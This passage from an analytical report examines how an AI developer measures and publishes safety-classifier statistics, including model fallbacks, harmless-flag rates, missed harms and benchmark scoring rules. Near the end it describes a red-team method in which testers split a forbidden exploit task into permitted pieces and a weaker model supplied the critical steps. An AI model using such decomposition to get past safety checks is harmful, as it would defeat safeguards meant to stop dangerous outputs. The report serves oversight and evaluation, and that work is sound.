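The effect on all fallbacks depends on how many of them biology had caused. Total fallbacks reportedly fell by 67% on Claude.ai but by only 7% on the developer platform. Those two figures are less well sourced than the 85%, so any conclusion from them is conditional. If biology caused a share $b$ of fallbacks before the update, and other fallbacks stayed the same, the total should fall by $0.85b$. That gives

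$$b_{\text{Claude.ai}} = \frac{0.67}{0.85} \approx 79\%, \qquad b_{\text{developer platform}} = \frac{0.07}{0.85} \approx 8\%$$

So biology would have caused most fallbacks on Claude.ai, the consumer app, and few on the developer platform. For every 100 fallbacks before the update, about 33 would remain on Claude.ai and 93 on the developer platform.

This calculation assumes that the 85% reduction held on each surface separately, which may be wrong. The update still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and companies on the developer platform may do more of that work than app users. If biology fallbacks fell by only 40% on the platform, biology would have caused about 17% of fallbacks there instead of 8%.

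If the 85% reduction also applied to the questions in the JMIR AI study, the share that switched would drop from 48.6% to about 7%. It could be lower still, because Anthropic aimed the update at everyday health questions in particular. Adiniaev and colleagues suggest repeating the test on the version that returned in July. Putting the same questions to the August version as well would show the actual drop with little effort.

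Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, describes the 85% as the reduction in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In August, it was the reduction in all biology fallbacks. Both statements can be true if elementary questions had caused nearly all of the biology fallbacks, or if fallbacks on professional questions fell by about as much. Otherwise, at least one of them is imprecise.

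The same announcement says that the new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, but these are different quantities. Part of the reduction came from letting Fable look for flaws in source code, which the old policy had barred, so those earlier interventions weren't errors by the check. Interventions per session is also an average, so ten interventions in 100 sessions could mean ten affected sessions or just one.

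None of these reductions measures how much harm the newer checks miss, since a classifier that flagged nothing would reduce fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure.

### A minimum report

A developer could fix most of these problems with a one-page report for each major version of the check. It would contain:

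1. the unit and the denominator of every rate
2. the dates covered and the version of the check
3. separate rates for each broad topic and each product
4. the harmless share of flags, with the sampling method and the uncertainty
5. an estimate of the harms missed
6. benchmark scores under three rules: blended, with refusals counted as failures, and for the primary model only

A developer can publish the number of requests, flags, substituted answers, sessions and affected users with almost no effort, and readers can then calculate whichever rate they need. UK AISI's evaluation software already gives testers some of this information. For each test task, it records whether any fallback occurred and how many requests the substitute served, including later turns on which no model declined.

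Dates and versions matter because the check can change while the model keeps its name. Fable 5 got a stricter cybersecurity check on July 1 and a narrower biology check in August. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the August update reached Anthropic's own apps and developer platform first, and other companies' cloud services were to follow, so for a while two customers using Fable 5 could get different biology checks. The refusal fields that Anthropic documents include the category of the flag but not the version of the check, so customers can only use dates to sort their logs by version. All the published rates discussed here predate Fable 5.2, the current version.

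A cancer patient in June would have learned much more from separate rates by topic and product than from the 5% average. Reductions need to be reported with base rates, since a fall of 85% could take a rate from 40% to 6% or from 0.4% to 0.06%. Outside testers may have trouble breaking rates down by topic. According to UK AISI, Anthropic's API doesn't report the category of a flag when a substitute answers, but Anthropic's own guide says the marker in the response includes it. UK AISI's account may describe an earlier version of the feature, but a tester who relied on that account could count fallbacks without knowing what caused them.

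### Harmless flags and missed harms

To estimate the harmless share of flags, a developer can have people review a random sample of flagged requests. If reviewers judge 340 of 400 to be harmless, the estimate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 88%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for requests whose purpose the reviewers can't determine. There may be many of these in dual-use work, so the report should list them separately.

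The sample also has to include companies whose Fable agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. If reviewers can't see those companies' requests, the estimate leaves out what may be the most specialised legitimate work.

Readers of current publications could easily mistake a refusal rate for a substitution rate. Anthropic's September system card reports that, in the Claude app, Fable 5 refused 0.59% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and Fable 5.1 refused 0.34%. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic states that it ran these tests without the additional classifiers it uses in production, so the rates measure only how often the model itself declines. They do not show that the product switched models on nearly half of a set of health questions in June.

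Anthropic's developer guide says the company charges for early refusals in categories with low *volumes* of false positives, while its help page says those categories have the lowest false positive *rates*. A category can have a low volume but a high rate if few people ask about it. For example, if a check flags 50 of the only 100 harmless requests on a narrow subject, the volume is tiny but the rate is 50%.

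Missed harms are much harder to estimate from ordinary traffic. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen requests that the check passed and find none harmful, the true share of harmful requests among those passed could still be as high as 0.03%. On the invented service with a million requests a day, that would be about 290 missed harms daily. Sampling more heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold would help, but it would miss harmful requests disguised well enough to score low.

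Using a language model as the reviewer makes larger samples practical but adds the model's own errors. If the model wrongly calls 1% of harmless requests harmful, it will flag about 100 missed harms in a sample of 10,000 requests that contains none. People would have to check all of those before the developer published a figure.

Deliberate attacks give better evidence, provided the report states the unit. For the Fable 5.1 system card, the testing company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. Zero out of 100 is a good result, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%.

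Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and made over 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits. According to Anthropic, it never got one from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, the testers split a forbidden task into pieces that the policy allows, such as a fix and a test for it. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. Still, a missed-harm rate per request would include no misses from those sessions, because each request was permissible by itself, so the report also needs a rate per attempted attack.

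### Scores under three rules

Benchmark scores need three rules because each rule measures something different. In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, the check flags 10, and the primary model solves 72 of the other 90. Of the 10 flagged tasks, the primary model would have solved 8, and the substitute solves 6.

| Rule | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Primary model only, with the check off | 80 | The model's full ability |
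| Blended | 78 | What a customer with fallback gets |
| Refusals counted as failures | 72 | What a customer without fallback gets |

The usefulness loss is the first score minus the second, here 2 points. The fallback's contribution is the second score minus the third, here 6 points. A reader who has only one of the scores can't calculate either difference. The first score usually has to come from the developer or from someone with trusted access.

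Scoring rejected answers differently for each model can distort a comparison. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic lists 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 17.1% for Fable 5. According to a note under the table, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened, while a substitute model completed such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the 14-point improvement may therefore come from the scoring, but readers can't tell how much without the number of affected tasks.

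### Who publishes these items now

Parts of every item already exist in public, scattered over announcements, help pages, system cards and outside tests:

| Item | Anthropic | Outside researchers and testers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and denominator | Share of sessions for June, with "session" undefined | Complete counts for 500 health questions from Adiniaev and colleagues |
| Dates and check version | Dates of major updates | Dates of each test |
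| Topic and product | Reductions for biology, and for cybersecurity in Claude Code | Rates for health questions and for particular benchmarks |
| Harmless share | Block rates on sampled defensive security work | Little beyond test questions, since outsiders can't sample real traffic |
| Harms missed | Share of harmful test examples flagged, and results of attacks | Attack results, mostly published through Anthropic |
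| Three scores | Blended and primary-only scores on some benchmarks | Blended scores and scores with refusals as failures, from Vals AI |

The largest gap in reporting is the share of flagged requests in real traffic that are harmless, which only the developer can measure. Benchmark scores are closer to complete. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 with its safeguards, and would only need to add a score that counts refusals as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two sets of scores from Vals AI, and only the set with the check turned off is missing.

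Companies that build on Claude can also publish rates for their own products. The API's usage records show which model answered each request, so the hospital's supplier could count flags, substituted answers and affected sessions without Anthropic's help. Only estimating the share of flagged requests that were harmless would take much work, and a supplier that knows its customers may be able to judge that better than Anthropic.

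### Whether detailed rates help attackers

A developer could object that such a report would help people get past the check. That risk depends on how detailed the report is. An attacker would learn almost nothing about which request will get through from a monthly rate for all of biology, but would learn much more from a table of rates for individual words, which the JMIR AI study shows is easy to make. A list of words that switch health questions does little damage, but a similar list for work on dangerous pathogens might save an attacker many attempts.

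Attackers learn far more from seeing their own request switched to the safer model than they could from an average over millions of other people's requests. Anthropic accepts that disclosure for the sake of honest users, so it would have little reason to withhold the monthly average substitution rate.

The estimate of missed harms is more sensitive, especially if it breaks the misses down by technique. A developer could publish one overall figure for each broad topic and give the breakdown to outside evaluators under confidentiality. Anthropic has an arrangement of this kind with the US government, and says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original Fable 5 safeguards and the stricter ones from July. A developer could also wait to publish a technique until it has fixed the weakness, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

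Publishing a rate can also pressure the developer to change the check just to improve the figure. If customers see only how many harmless requests the check flags, the developer can lower that number by loosening the check, even though it will then miss more harms. The reverse can happen if regulators see only the harms missed, since flagging more requests reduces missed harms but also catches more harmless requests. A developer should therefore publish both numbers for the same version of the check and the same dates.
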